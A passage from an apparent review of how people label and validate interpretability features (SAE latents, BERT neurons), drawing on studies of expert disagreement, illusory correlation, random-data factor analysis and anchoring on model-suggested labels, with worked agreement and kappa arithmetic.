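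Specialists also disagree about their own material when no network is involved. In *Gold-standard of HER2 breast cancer biopsies using supervised learning* (2022), three experts scored patches of breast tissue for HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing a treatment. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55. Pathologists who disagree this much about single patches will probably also disagree, at least sometimes, about what a set of patches has in common.

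Some medical studies ask specialists to judge the system's final output rather than its features. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), a language model described SAE features of chest X-rays, the researchers assembled the descriptions into radiology reports, and a specialist radiologist assessed their quality. This is a sensible test of a report-writing system, but a report can be useful even if one of the features behind it is mislabeled. With only one radiologist, the study also couldn't measure agreement between raters.

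Pathologists can contribute their knowledge before anyone names a feature. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, worked with a model of prostate tissue. Doctors grade prostate cancer by the shapes its glands form, using three patterns numbered 3 to 5. In an existing dataset, three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure on each of 1,015 small tissue samples, without ever seeing an SAE feature.

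The researchers first trained an SAE with 2,048 features on other biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 of the outlined samples, so that a few features could predict what share of the three pathologists had marked each spot as a given structure. If a feature contributed to the prediction for a structure, the researchers named it after that structure. Using the share rather than a single verdict kept the pathologists' disagreements in the data. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that experts often disagree about pattern 5 and about cribriform glands, which have several round holes, like a sieve.

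The researchers named 69 features, covering six structures, and checked them on tissue they had not used for naming. For cribriform glands, the named features scored a spot with such glands higher than a spot without them about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Removing the named features for one of the three cancer patterns eliminated between 49 and 98 percent of the grading network's predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features did.

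These tests are stronger evidence than a rating because they compare the names with new tissue and with the network's behaviour. But the extra training partly fitted the SAE's features to the pathologists' categories, so the method is less informative about what the original model had learned by itself. It also leaves 1,979 features unnamed, including any that respond to something pathologists have no category for.

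Even the named features do not always fit one category. Most features named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland) are also named for cords (thin strands of tumour cells). Pathologists often marked the two in the same places. A specialist who saw only the first name might think the feature was more selective than it is.

*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) notes that earlier work took the meaning of SAE units from human review or cell annotations, and that pathologists had interpreted features to audit and steer one model, Virchow2. The paper instead proposes a way to score, without human labels, whether a model has a unit that follows a cell's identity. This score could confirm that a unit follows a known cell type, but it would be of little help with a unit that responds to a scratch on the slide.

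### Missing a pattern and reading in too much

A person who has never studied tissue might look at top-activating images of cribriform glands and see only purple blobs. She might label them "purple cells", which fits nearly every stained slide, or say that they have no pattern. A study that counted her answer would record a clear feature as uninterpretable. She might still do well in a prediction task, because she could notice the round holes and choose another image with them. This may partly explain why lay people did so well in Borowski and colleagues' experiment.

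Background knowledge also helps with non-technical material. One of the latents in Wang and colleagues' study comes from a model trained on restaurant reviews. Llama 3 labelled it as Southern-style restaurants and bars that serve traditional American comfort food. The paper lists three of the businesses that activate it, all in Nashville: a fried-chicken restaurant, a bar that serves American food, and a Mexican restaurant.

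The Mexican restaurant does not fit the label, but the city fits all three examples. Someone who works on recommendations would expect this, because people mostly eat near where they live or travel, so a model that learns from their choices is likely to learn about places. A simpler method in the same study, which picks out distinctive words, produced "Nashville". Three examples are too few to tell whether the latent responds to the city, the cooking or both, but a rater who thought only about food might accept the published label.

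Specialists can make the opposite mistake because they know so much about what usually goes together. One disputed label in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* was "Cardiogenic Shock", which is a dangerous failure of blood flow caused by a failing heart. Infection and blood loss can also cause shock, and the measurements tied to the latent were not enough to tell the types apart.

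A language model wrote that label, but a clinician could easily have written it too. Doctors learn to infer a cause from incomplete signs because they have to choose a treatment. When they label a latent the same way, they may name a diagnosis that the network does not represent. An untrained rater might write "low blood pressure and a fast pulse", which is less impressive but perhaps more accurate.

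A prediction task could reveal the mistake, because a clinician who thought the latent represented the diagnosis would expect it to stay inactive for a patient whose shock came from an infection. All three errors that clinicians made in Bouchacourt and Brison's study were of this kind. Three errors are too few to establish a tendency, and a language model wrote the labels, so the clinicians may only have trusted a label that was already too narrow.

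## Do people find patterns in examples chosen at random?

The measurements behind the clinicians' disputed labels were related, even if the labels claimed too much. Raters can also report a pattern where there is none, and the only way to learn how often this happens is to show people unrelated examples. A puzzling neuron led Bolukbasi and colleagues to do this in their BERT study, whose counts appeared earlier in the discussion of kappa.

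### One neuron, three meanings

The researchers ran 164,246 Quora questions through BERT and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top questions were about what songs meant, including Eric Clapton's "Angel" and one by Johnny Cash. A rater who saw only these would probably have written "questions about the meaning of songs".

In a search of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium, a pilot ramming a German bomber, or a record contract for Queen. In a search of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. All three searches used the same neuron and differed only in the sentences searched.

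Each label fits its own page well but fails on the other two. Songs, dates and pockets may share a more abstract property, but a rater could hardly guess it from any one page. Neuron 221 was not unusual. The study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text, the fourth of which was another sample of Wikipedia.

### A blind test with random sentences

The researchers also tested how readily people see patterns. Six annotators from the research team divided up the sets of ten sentences for neurons, random directions and random draws, with two people judging each set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

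A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a similar length or a phrase like "coat of arms". Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 sets for neurons, 82 percent of the 33 sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the 29 sets of sentences chosen at random.

The 14 percent figure understates how often the annotators saw patterns, because it counts a false alarm only when both annotators reported a pattern in the same set. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets (52 percent), including the 11 on which they split. Of the 58 individual answers, 19 were yes, a false-alarm rate of 33 percent. This rate is more relevant to several of the best-known SAE studies, which had one rater per latent.

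A set also counted toward the 14 percent if the two annotators found different patterns in it, so the figure doesn't measure how often they saw the same one. Two people who each said yes to a random third of the sets would both say yes to about 11 percent of them.

All these figures are rough because they come from only 29 sets. The 95 percent interval is about 6 to 31 percent for the 14 percent figure and about 34 to 69 percent for the 52 percent figure.

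The collection of text seems to have mattered a great deal. The paper gives its counts by collection, from which one can work out how many of the individual answers were yes:

| Collection | Neurons | Random directions | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 7 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Wikipedia passages | 16 of 16 | 22 of 24 | 8 of 18 |
| Wikipedia, second sample | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 18 |
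| Novels | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Nobody found a pattern in random Quora questions, but people said there was one in 42 percent of their answers about random Wikipedia sentences. Many Wikipedia sentences are about places, dates, wars or census figures, so ten random ones will often include several on one of these subjects. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute the patterns in random sets to the topics that dominate each collection. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of text therefore does not reliably predict the rate on another.

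The annotators also differed in how many patterns they recorded, from an average of 0.56 per set to 1.6. Part of the gap may be because they did not all judge the same sets, but the researchers suspected that some patterns came more from an annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

The patterns annotators reported in random sets covered 5.05 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 6.80 for neurons and 6.89 for random directions. The sizes overlapped considerably, with standard deviations of 2.0 for random sets and 2.4 for neurons. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a pattern from a random set would be larger than a pattern from a neuron nearly three times in ten. Small size is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is not enough to tell whether a particular pattern came from a random set.

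### A real pattern with the wrong meaning

Annotators reported a pattern more often for random directions than for neurons, 91 percent of the time against 84. The Quora results are evidence that they were not imagining these patterns. Working blind, the same team found no pattern in Quora questions chosen at random, but found one every time in the top questions for a random direction, because those questions did resemble one another.

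A rater can make two different errors. The first is to see a pattern in examples that have no more in common than any ten examples would. The second is to see correctly what the examples share but wrongly conclude that the feature represents it. The invented latent's medical label is an error of the second kind, because it was true of the six snippets but not of the latent.

For random directions, mistaken meaning is by far the more common error. Annotators found a pattern in 33 percent of random sets. If they would have found one in the same share of these sets even without real similarity among the sentences, that would account for at most 33 of the 91 percentage points, and the other 58 would have to come from real similarity.

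The similarity comes from the way BERT arranges sentences. The model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. The sentence's score on a direction v is

s = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

where the x values are the sentence's numbers. For a neuron, v is 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. The scores of two sentences x and y differ by v · (x − y), which can never exceed the length of v times the distance between the two points. For a random v of length one, the difference is typically the distance divided by √768, or about 28. If two sentences lie four times closer together than most, their scores will typically be four times closer too, whichever direction one picks.

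BERT places similar sentences near one another. If a question about a song lyric scores very high on a random direction, other questions about song lyrics tend to score high too. The ten highest-scoring sentences then share a theme, even though nobody chose the direction to represent anything and the model may not use it.

The same geometry explains the three readings of neuron 221. The four collections occupy regions of the space separate enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers. A direction points to a different cluster of sentences at the edge of each region, and each cluster has its own theme.

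Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how closely a direction's top sentences resembled a cluster of near neighbours. The measure averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the local-cluster explanation, though the researchers point out that the measure alone cannot distinguish a local cluster from a direction with a general meaning. The change in themes from one collection to the next is stronger evidence.

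A few unusual sentences also ranked in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten Quora questions for 56 neurons, and the 1 percent of questions farthest from all the others filled 48 percent of the top-ten places. Because the same questions kept recurring, several neurons seemed to detect quotation marks inside quotation marks. Patterns still appeared after the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent of questions, so these outliers only partly explain the patterns.

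BERT does have directions with a more general meaning. For 915 common words and word fragments, the researchers checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs passed, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent passed in all four collections, though this is still far above the almost zero expected by chance. A rater who works from one collection will mostly see relationships that do not hold in the others.

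A second annotator helps distinguish neurons from random sets of examples. One annotator said yes about two and a half times as often for neurons as for random sets, and both said yes nearly six times as often. The second annotator did not help distinguish neurons from random directions, because both annotators saw the same real theme. Automatic scoring has a related weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

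### The arithmetic of loose patterns

Even a careful rater will find patterns in random sets if the standard for a pattern is low enough. Suppose that 10 percent of the sentences in a collection mention a war. The chance that at least three of ten random sentences do so is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.070

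The 7 percent chance is for wars alone, but the rater would also accept sport, music, numbers, sentence length and many other properties. If there are 20 such properties, each present in 10 percent of sentences and independent of the others, the chance that at least one appears in three or more of the ten sentences is 1 − 0.930²⁰, or 77 percent.

Raising the required number of sentences soon removes these coincidences, provided the properties are rare:

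| Sentences required, out of 10 | One property, held by 10% | Any of 20 properties, each held by 10% | Any of 20 properties, each held by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.3% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 0.02% | 19% |

If a pattern must cover seven sentences, a property from the rarer group will meet that threshold by chance in about one random set in 5,500. A property from the group held by 30 percent of sentences will meet it in almost one set in five. Vague labels tend to describe common properties, so "mentions a place" needs much more support from the examples than "mentions a lighthouse".

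These assumptions are crude. Real properties overlap, as wars and dates do, which lowers the chance that some pattern will appear. But a rater can make up a property after reading the sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of 20, which gives her many more chances to find a pattern.

The BERT annotators were stricter than the three-sentence minimum required them to be. If they had reported every coincidence among 20 properties, each held by 10 percent of sentences, they would have reported a pattern in 77 percent of random sets instead of 33 percent, and the average pattern would have covered 3.2 sentences instead of 5.05. They probably ignored many small coincidences and reported the larger ones, which would mostly involve common properties.

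Showing raters more examples also makes coincidental patterns less likely. If a rater sees 20 sentences instead of ten, and a pattern must cover six of them instead of three, the chance that at least one of the 20 rarer properties qualifies by coincidence falls from 77 to 20 percent. The two raters of attention latents who required a clear pattern in all of the top 20 examples were even less likely to be misled by coincidence. Even a property held by half of all snippets would appear in all 20 random ones only about once in a million sets.

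This arithmetic doesn't help when the examples share a real property other than the feature's meaning. For example, a label can fit all 20 top examples because they come from one cluster, or because all the text in the collection is medical.

### Seeing what one expects

Clinicians in the 1960s made a similar mistake with the Draw-a-Person test, a widely used test in which a patient draws people and the clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which details of a drawing went with which traits. Of these clinicians, 91 percent said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82 percent said a large or emphasized head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found that such details did not indicate the traits.

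The Chapmans then gave students drawings, each paired at random with two statements about the person who had made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. When asked which details went with which traits, the students named the same pairs as the clinicians, including odd eyes with suspicion and broad shoulders with manliness. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, meaning a relationship that people report when it is actually absent, weaker or reversed. They found the same thing with inkblots in 1969.

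In projective tests, patients are supposed to reveal themselves by what they project onto ambiguous material. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, suggested that clinicians also project their own expectations onto the patients' responses.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, repeated the exercise with handwriting. People who knew nothing of graphology, the practice of reading character from handwriting, studied 40 handwritten copies of a recipe. The researchers had randomly paired each copy with an invented personality profile. When participants judged how closely features of the writing went with traits, their answers tended to match graphologists' claims, such as that large writing goes with egotism.

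In a second experiment, King and Koehler built real correlations of 0.98 into the cases. Large writing went with egotism for some participants and with modesty for others. Even after allowing for these correlations, the researchers found that judgments leaned towards the graphologists' claims. King and Koehler traced the bias to the words, since "large" seems closer in meaning to "egotistical" than to "modest".

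Research on graphology also shows how such associations can produce agreement without accuracy. In a review that King and Koehler cite, graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at 0.42 on average, and those of untrained people at 0.30. The estimated correlation between people's inferences from the writing and the writer's personality was only 0.12, and flaws in some of the studies may have inflated that figure.

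King and Koehler describe several ways an association between words could mislead people. It could lead them to look for some relationships and overlook others, and affect how they interpret ambiguous cases. They could also give more weight to the cases that fit the association and remember those cases more easily. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) similarly explained illusory correlation by people's habit of judging how frequent something is from how easily examples come to mind.

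The same steps could mislead a rater reading the invented latent's page. After two snippets about doses, she thinks of medicine. She then reads "has lost 3 kg since her last visit" as a note about a patient, although it might equally come from a slimming club. By the sixth snippet, she seems to have six pieces of evidence for the medical reading, but at least one of them seemed medical only because she already had medicine in mind.

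Watts and colleagues explain the error with a table of four cells. To judge whether two things go together, one needs to know how often both occur, how often each occurs alone, and how often neither does. People pay too much attention to the cases in which both occur. Someone who looks at a page of top-activating examples has little choice in the matter:

| | Latent strongly active | Latent weak or inactive |
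|---|---|---|
| Text is medical | On the page | Not on the page |
| Text is not medical | On the page, if there is any | Not on the page |

The right-hand column would show whether medical text is unusually common among the examples or just common in the collection. Without it, the rater has to guess how often the property occurs elsewhere, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on that guess.

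### Who is prone to it

Experience does not always stop people from seeing patterns that aren't there. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which Dowling and Graham paired the names of scales from a standard personality questionnaire with ten statements about behaviour, so that no statement appeared with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates reported a relationship for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. Ten statements is a small number, but the result would make sense if the course had taught the graduate students more associations.

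Fear can have a similar effect. In a 1989 study, women who were afraid of snakes or spiders watched slides that were each followed by a shock, a tone or nothing. Each outcome followed every kind of picture equally often, but the women overestimated how often a shock followed pictures of the animal they feared. A researcher who is worried about deception in language models may likewise be quick to see it in an ambiguous set of snippets, though this is a large extrapolation from a study of snakes and spiders.

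People differ in how readily they see patterns that aren't there. In *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (2021), 100 people saw records in which taking a medicine had no bearing on recovery. Only 10 noted that the two were unrelated, and ratings of the medicine's effectiveness ranged from 0 to 97, with an average of 43. In another task, participants drew beads until they felt ready to answer a question. Those who drew fewer tended to rate the useless medicine higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). A rater who settles on the first plausible label may resemble the people who drew few beads.

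It is unclear whether the illusion fades with more evidence. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019) contrasts two earlier studies of illusory correlation in stereotypes. In one, the effect appeared early and vanished after more cases, but in the other it persisted through an even longer series. Participants in the first study made judgments every few cases, while those in the second made them only at the end, so frequent judgments may have helped dispel the illusion.

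Warning people about illusory correlation may not do much to reduce it. Watts and colleagues report that telling people about other biases, such as hindsight bias, has mostly failed to reduce them, and they knew of no similar test for illusory correlation. But they cite one 2011 study in which people saw fewer false relationships once they understood when they were likely to make mistakes.

These experiments probably make people seem more prone to seeing false patterns than they are when judging features. The Chapmans asked students which details went with which traits, which implied that there was something to find. The BERT annotators could say that a set had no pattern, and they said so in two thirds of their answers about random sets. Raters may report false patterns more often when asked only "What do these examples have in common?" than when "nothing" is offered as an acceptable answer.

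### Names for random numbers

The closest parallel to naming latents is naming factors in factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many measurements with a few underlying quantities called factors. Each factor has a weight, or loading, on each of the original measurements. The researcher names a factor by looking at the measurements with the largest loadings, much as a rater labels a latent by looking at its strongest examples.

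*On the interpretation of factor analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) presented what looked like an ordinary study in which 50 employees had rated their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors accounted for 71 percent of the variance, and the authors found them rather easy to name. Supervisors who scored high on "social leadership" were warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious, while those who scored high on "docility" were patient, shallow and not aggressive. The authors could also recall published studies that seemed to support the results.

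The authors had invented the employees, taken their ratings from a published book of random numbers, and assigned the trait names arbitrarily before running the analysis.

Random ratings can produce seemingly meaningful groups of traits because some traits correlate by chance. Twenty traits form 190 pairs, and with 50 sets of random ratings, about 9 or 10 of those pairs will have a correlation that passes the usual test of significance. The analysis groups these chance correlations, and naming the groups makes them seem meaningful. "Kindness", "sincerity" and "tactfulness" each had only one trait with a large loading, so each name had to fit only that trait. The authors used "fascism" to describe supervisors who were insensitive, undemocratic and responsible, although the name fits only the first two traits.

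This was a demonstration rather than an experiment. The authors chose the names themselves, knowing what the data were, and asked no one else to try. It shows that random factors can be given plausible names, but not how often an honest analyst would do so.

To check whether the danger was real, they read 46 published studies that used the method. Thirty gave no measure of reliability, and 21 of those gave no measure of validity either. Several reported results that seemed no more impressive than those from the random numbers. The proposed remedies included running the same analysis on random data for comparison and writing down the expected factors in advance. They cite a 1967 paper by J. L. Horn on the difficulties with the second remedy, chiefly that the analyst still has to make many subjective choices about the procedure.

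Random numbers have no structure to misread, so the example illustrates only how people name patterns that are not there. An earlier paper, *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967), illustrated how an analysis can misread structure that does exist. Armstrong built the data from a simple model with known factors that explained the data perfectly. The analysis accounted for a large share of the variance but failed to identify those factors. An SAE could likewise rebuild a network's activations accurately from latents that do not match what the network represents, and a rater who labelled each latent sensibly would have no reason to notice.

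## Does seeing a proposed label change the judgment?

Armstrong and Soelberg had to think up names for their random factors, but people who judge network features are often given a label, usually written by a language model, and only have to say whether it fits. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate a neuron's label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label describes them. The experts who rated labels for recommendation models worked in much the same way.

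### Writing a label or checking one

Alternatively, raters can look for a pattern before they see anyone else's answer. Raters in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study typed in their own explanations, and raters in *Jumping Ahead* also gave short explanations. If a machine-written label exists, a researcher can compare it with the raters' labels afterwards.

The two procedures can give different results for the invented latent that responds to units of measurement. Two raters who write their own labels may disagree about whether medicine is part of its meaning. The researcher can see from that disagreement that the snippets support more than one reading. If the researcher instead shows both raters the medical label, both will probably say it fits. They would also say yes to "units of measurement after a number", so they would agree perfectly whichever label they saw.

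Checking a proposed label takes less effort than writing one, and nobody has to decide whether "Wing" and "Open Wing" mean the same thing. The risk of bias is also fairly low if raters only mark which examples fit the label, as the workers in Oikarinen and colleagues' study did, because they aren't asked to judge the neuron itself.

### How a shown label can mislead

Anchoring is the pull of a suggested answer on a later judgment. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, trace the term to a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, which showed that an uninformative number can bias people's numerical estimates. Later studies found a weaker effect in experts. A rater who would have written "units of measurement" on her own may start from the medical label she is shown and see no need to change it.

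The label also directs her attention to signs of medicine, and nothing on the page prompts her to ask whether the latent responds to other measurements.

Vague labels are even easier to accept. "Text with specific details" fits all six snippets, but it also fits recipes, railway timetables and most news reports. Common properties often turn up in examples by chance, so a rater's "yes, it fits" is much weaker evidence for a vague label than for a precise one, although the two answers look identical in the data.

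Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the usual procedure measures only recall, which here means the share of strongly activating inputs that the label fits, so a label that fits everything has perfect recall. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) partly addresses this by having raters also score precision, which is low if a label is more general or more specific than what the images show. That score would penalize "text with specific details" but not the false label "measurements in medical notes", which matches the level of detail in the snippets.

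Automatic scores can have the same weakness. *From Input to Output* first scored a description of a feature's effects by how many of the ten most strongly promoted words it covered. Broad descriptions did well because they could cover all ten, so the researchers began subtracting points for any suppressed words a description also covered.

### Policy experts with a model's suggestions

There seems to be no published experiment in which raters judged the same network features with the true label, with another feature's label and with no label. The closest controlled evidence comes from text annotation, where people assign topics or other categories to passages.

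In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts on international policy annotated interviews about AI policy in India. They agreed on a list of 20 topics, and then each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts. Each expert worked alone on one transcript and had to check and correct GPT-4's topic assignments on the other. For each of the four transcripts, one expert worked alone and a different expert worked with GPT-4's suggestions.

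The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.439 when they worked alone and 0.715 when they saw its suggestions. The paper prints these figures as 43.9 and 71.5 percent, but they are not the percentage of answers that matched.

| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, working alone | Kappa with GPT-4, seeing its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
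| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference, but their test treats about 176 pairs of paragraphs as independent, even though all the answers came from four people. A t-test on the four experts' changes gives a p-value of about 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.63 for the average rise. Agreement rose for all four experts, so the suggestions probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

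The researchers conclude that the experts became anchored to the suggestions. But agreement with the model would also rise if experts accepted correct topics they would otherwise have missed, and there was no independent answer key to show whether the annotations got better or worse. The experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96, excluding one who was interrupted.

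An earlier stage of the study offers better evidence that suggestions can narrow what people look for. Two experts who drew up topic lists without help found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. Two others who were given the model's list of 22 topics found 14 and 12, which they combined into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics instead of adding their own. All four experts later agreed on 20 topics, five of which did not appear in the model's list in any form. One of the five was "Policing & Surveillance", whose inclusion the experts strongly defended. But with only two experts in each group, some of the difference may have come from the individuals.

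### Crowdworkers with a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. It mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers read each excerpt in each condition and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Workers saw either no suggestions or GPT-4's labels, which appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

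The researchers counted a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five workers picked it. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. All five workers agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38 percent when the form highlighted them.

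Workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although they also had to answer an extra question about how good the suggestions were. They felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they did about as well as the other workers on questions that tested their understanding. A rater's confidence in a label she has been shown may therefore be weak evidence that she has checked it well.

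The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. The crowd identified "Basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 excerpts without suggestions, and in 19 when workers saw GPT-4's labels as plain text.

Labels from people who have seen a model's answers are also a poor standard for judging that model. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds false ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted crowd workers, but 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, another language model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A study that uses people to validate a model's feature labels could inflate the model's score in the same way.

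These labels were open to interpretation, and the unassisted workers often disagreed, so their majority answer was not necessarily right. Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists, who might be better at resisting bad suggestions. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but raters might then trust them more and check them less.

### Different suggestions for the same sentence

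A good way to tell whether suggestions help people or bias them is to give different people different suggestions for the same item. Berzak and colleagues did this for grammar, using five trained students and two parsers, which are programs that mark how the words in a sentence depend on one another. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected the first parser's output, another corrected the second's, and a third corrected an annotation that a fourth had made from scratch. The students did not know where the annotations they were correcting came from.

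If the students had fixed every error, the three corrected versions would have been nearly the same, and it would not have mattered which one the researchers used to grade the parsers. But it mattered a good deal:

| Starting point for the corrected version | First parser's score | Second parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| The first parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
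| The second parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human standard, but each outscored the other on the version that began as its own output. The fifth student then judged the disagreements without knowing which version was which. Judges preferred the version that began with a student's annotation in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of disagreement. This is direct evidence that human reviewers left some of the parsers' mistakes uncorrected.

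The mistakes that reviewers missed were mostly ones that only one parser had made. Judges preferred the human alternative 74 to 85 percent of the time when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, but only 52 to 58 percent of the time when both parsers had made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest letting people review answers that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. The same approach might work for feature labels, but language models can share a bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd.

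An older study was more favourable to suggestions. Berzak and colleagues report that Marcus and colleagues, in 1993, found 92.8 percent agreement among people who marked parts of speech from scratch and 96.5 percent among people who corrected a program's output, and that Marcus's team judged the corrected output to be of higher quality. Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the annotations made from scratch, which Marcus's team did not, and this may partly explain the different result. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether a project can afford that second person.

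How easily people catch a bad suggestion also depends on what is wrong with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82 percent of errors in the digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A feature label that is slightly too narrow resembles the last kind of error, since a rater can't find it by comparing the label with the page. The study had no group without suggestions, so it does not show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone.

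Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. A rating form that asks for a better label only when a rater rejects the proposed one may therefore encourage raters to accept it. People with unfavourable attitudes to AI caught more errors, but a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

### When a suggestion helps

Raters working alone miss things too. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), people who labelled features often chose a subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A rater who had thought only about politics could check the examples again if she saw the suggestion "plural nouns". The suggestion would be useful even if she rejected it.

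In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed that suggested explanations both helped and misled people judging SAE latents. Three interpretability researchers used a system that showed each latent's activating examples together with explanations from three language models. For one latent, an expert could not find a pattern and took the idea of "careful examination of records" from the explanations. The expert then returned to the examples, found several that did not fit, and decided that the explanations needed revision.

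Another expert usually read the explanations first. For one latent, this expert read "missing", looked for that in the examples, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other latents. Seeing the explanation first made the expert too strict, probably because the expert looked for matches too close to its wording.

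The two experts who read the examples first made no such reversals, and Kim and colleagues recommend that systems enforce this order. The study had three participants who each chose their own way of working, so it can't separate the effect of the order from other differences between them. It does show that anchoring can lead to false rejections as well as false acceptances.

An annotator in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reported being more alert to the category "Obedient" after seeing a model's annotations. This could mean that the annotator had learned to notice real cases or had begun to see them where there were none. For a more independent check, the researchers relied on a second annotator who had not seen the model's results.

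A bad label may make judgments worse than no label would. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learning to predict an image classifier's decisions did worse with uninformative explanations than with none. Those explanations concerned whole decisions rather than features, so the evidence is indirect.

### Agreement without information

A simple model shows how much agreement copying can produce. Suppose a form suggests "fits" for half of the features and "does not fit" for the other half. Two raters each copy the suggestion with probability d and otherwise toss a coin. With probability d², both copy, and their answers always match. Otherwise at least one answer is a coin toss, so they match half the time:

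observed agreement = d² + (1 − d²) / 2 = (1 + d²) / 2

Each rater says yes half the time, so expected agreement is 1/2, and

kappa = ((1 + d²) / 2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = d²

If each rater copies the suggested label 70 percent of the time, kappa is 0.49. That is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, although neither rater has looked at any features and the suggestions may be random.

If the form suggests "fits" every time, each rater says yes 85 percent of the time, either by copying or by coin flip. Raw agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, the same as with the mixed suggestions. The agreement expected by chance is also 74.5 percent, so kappa is 0. Kappa therefore detects blanket approval but not the copying of suggestions that vary from one feature to the next.

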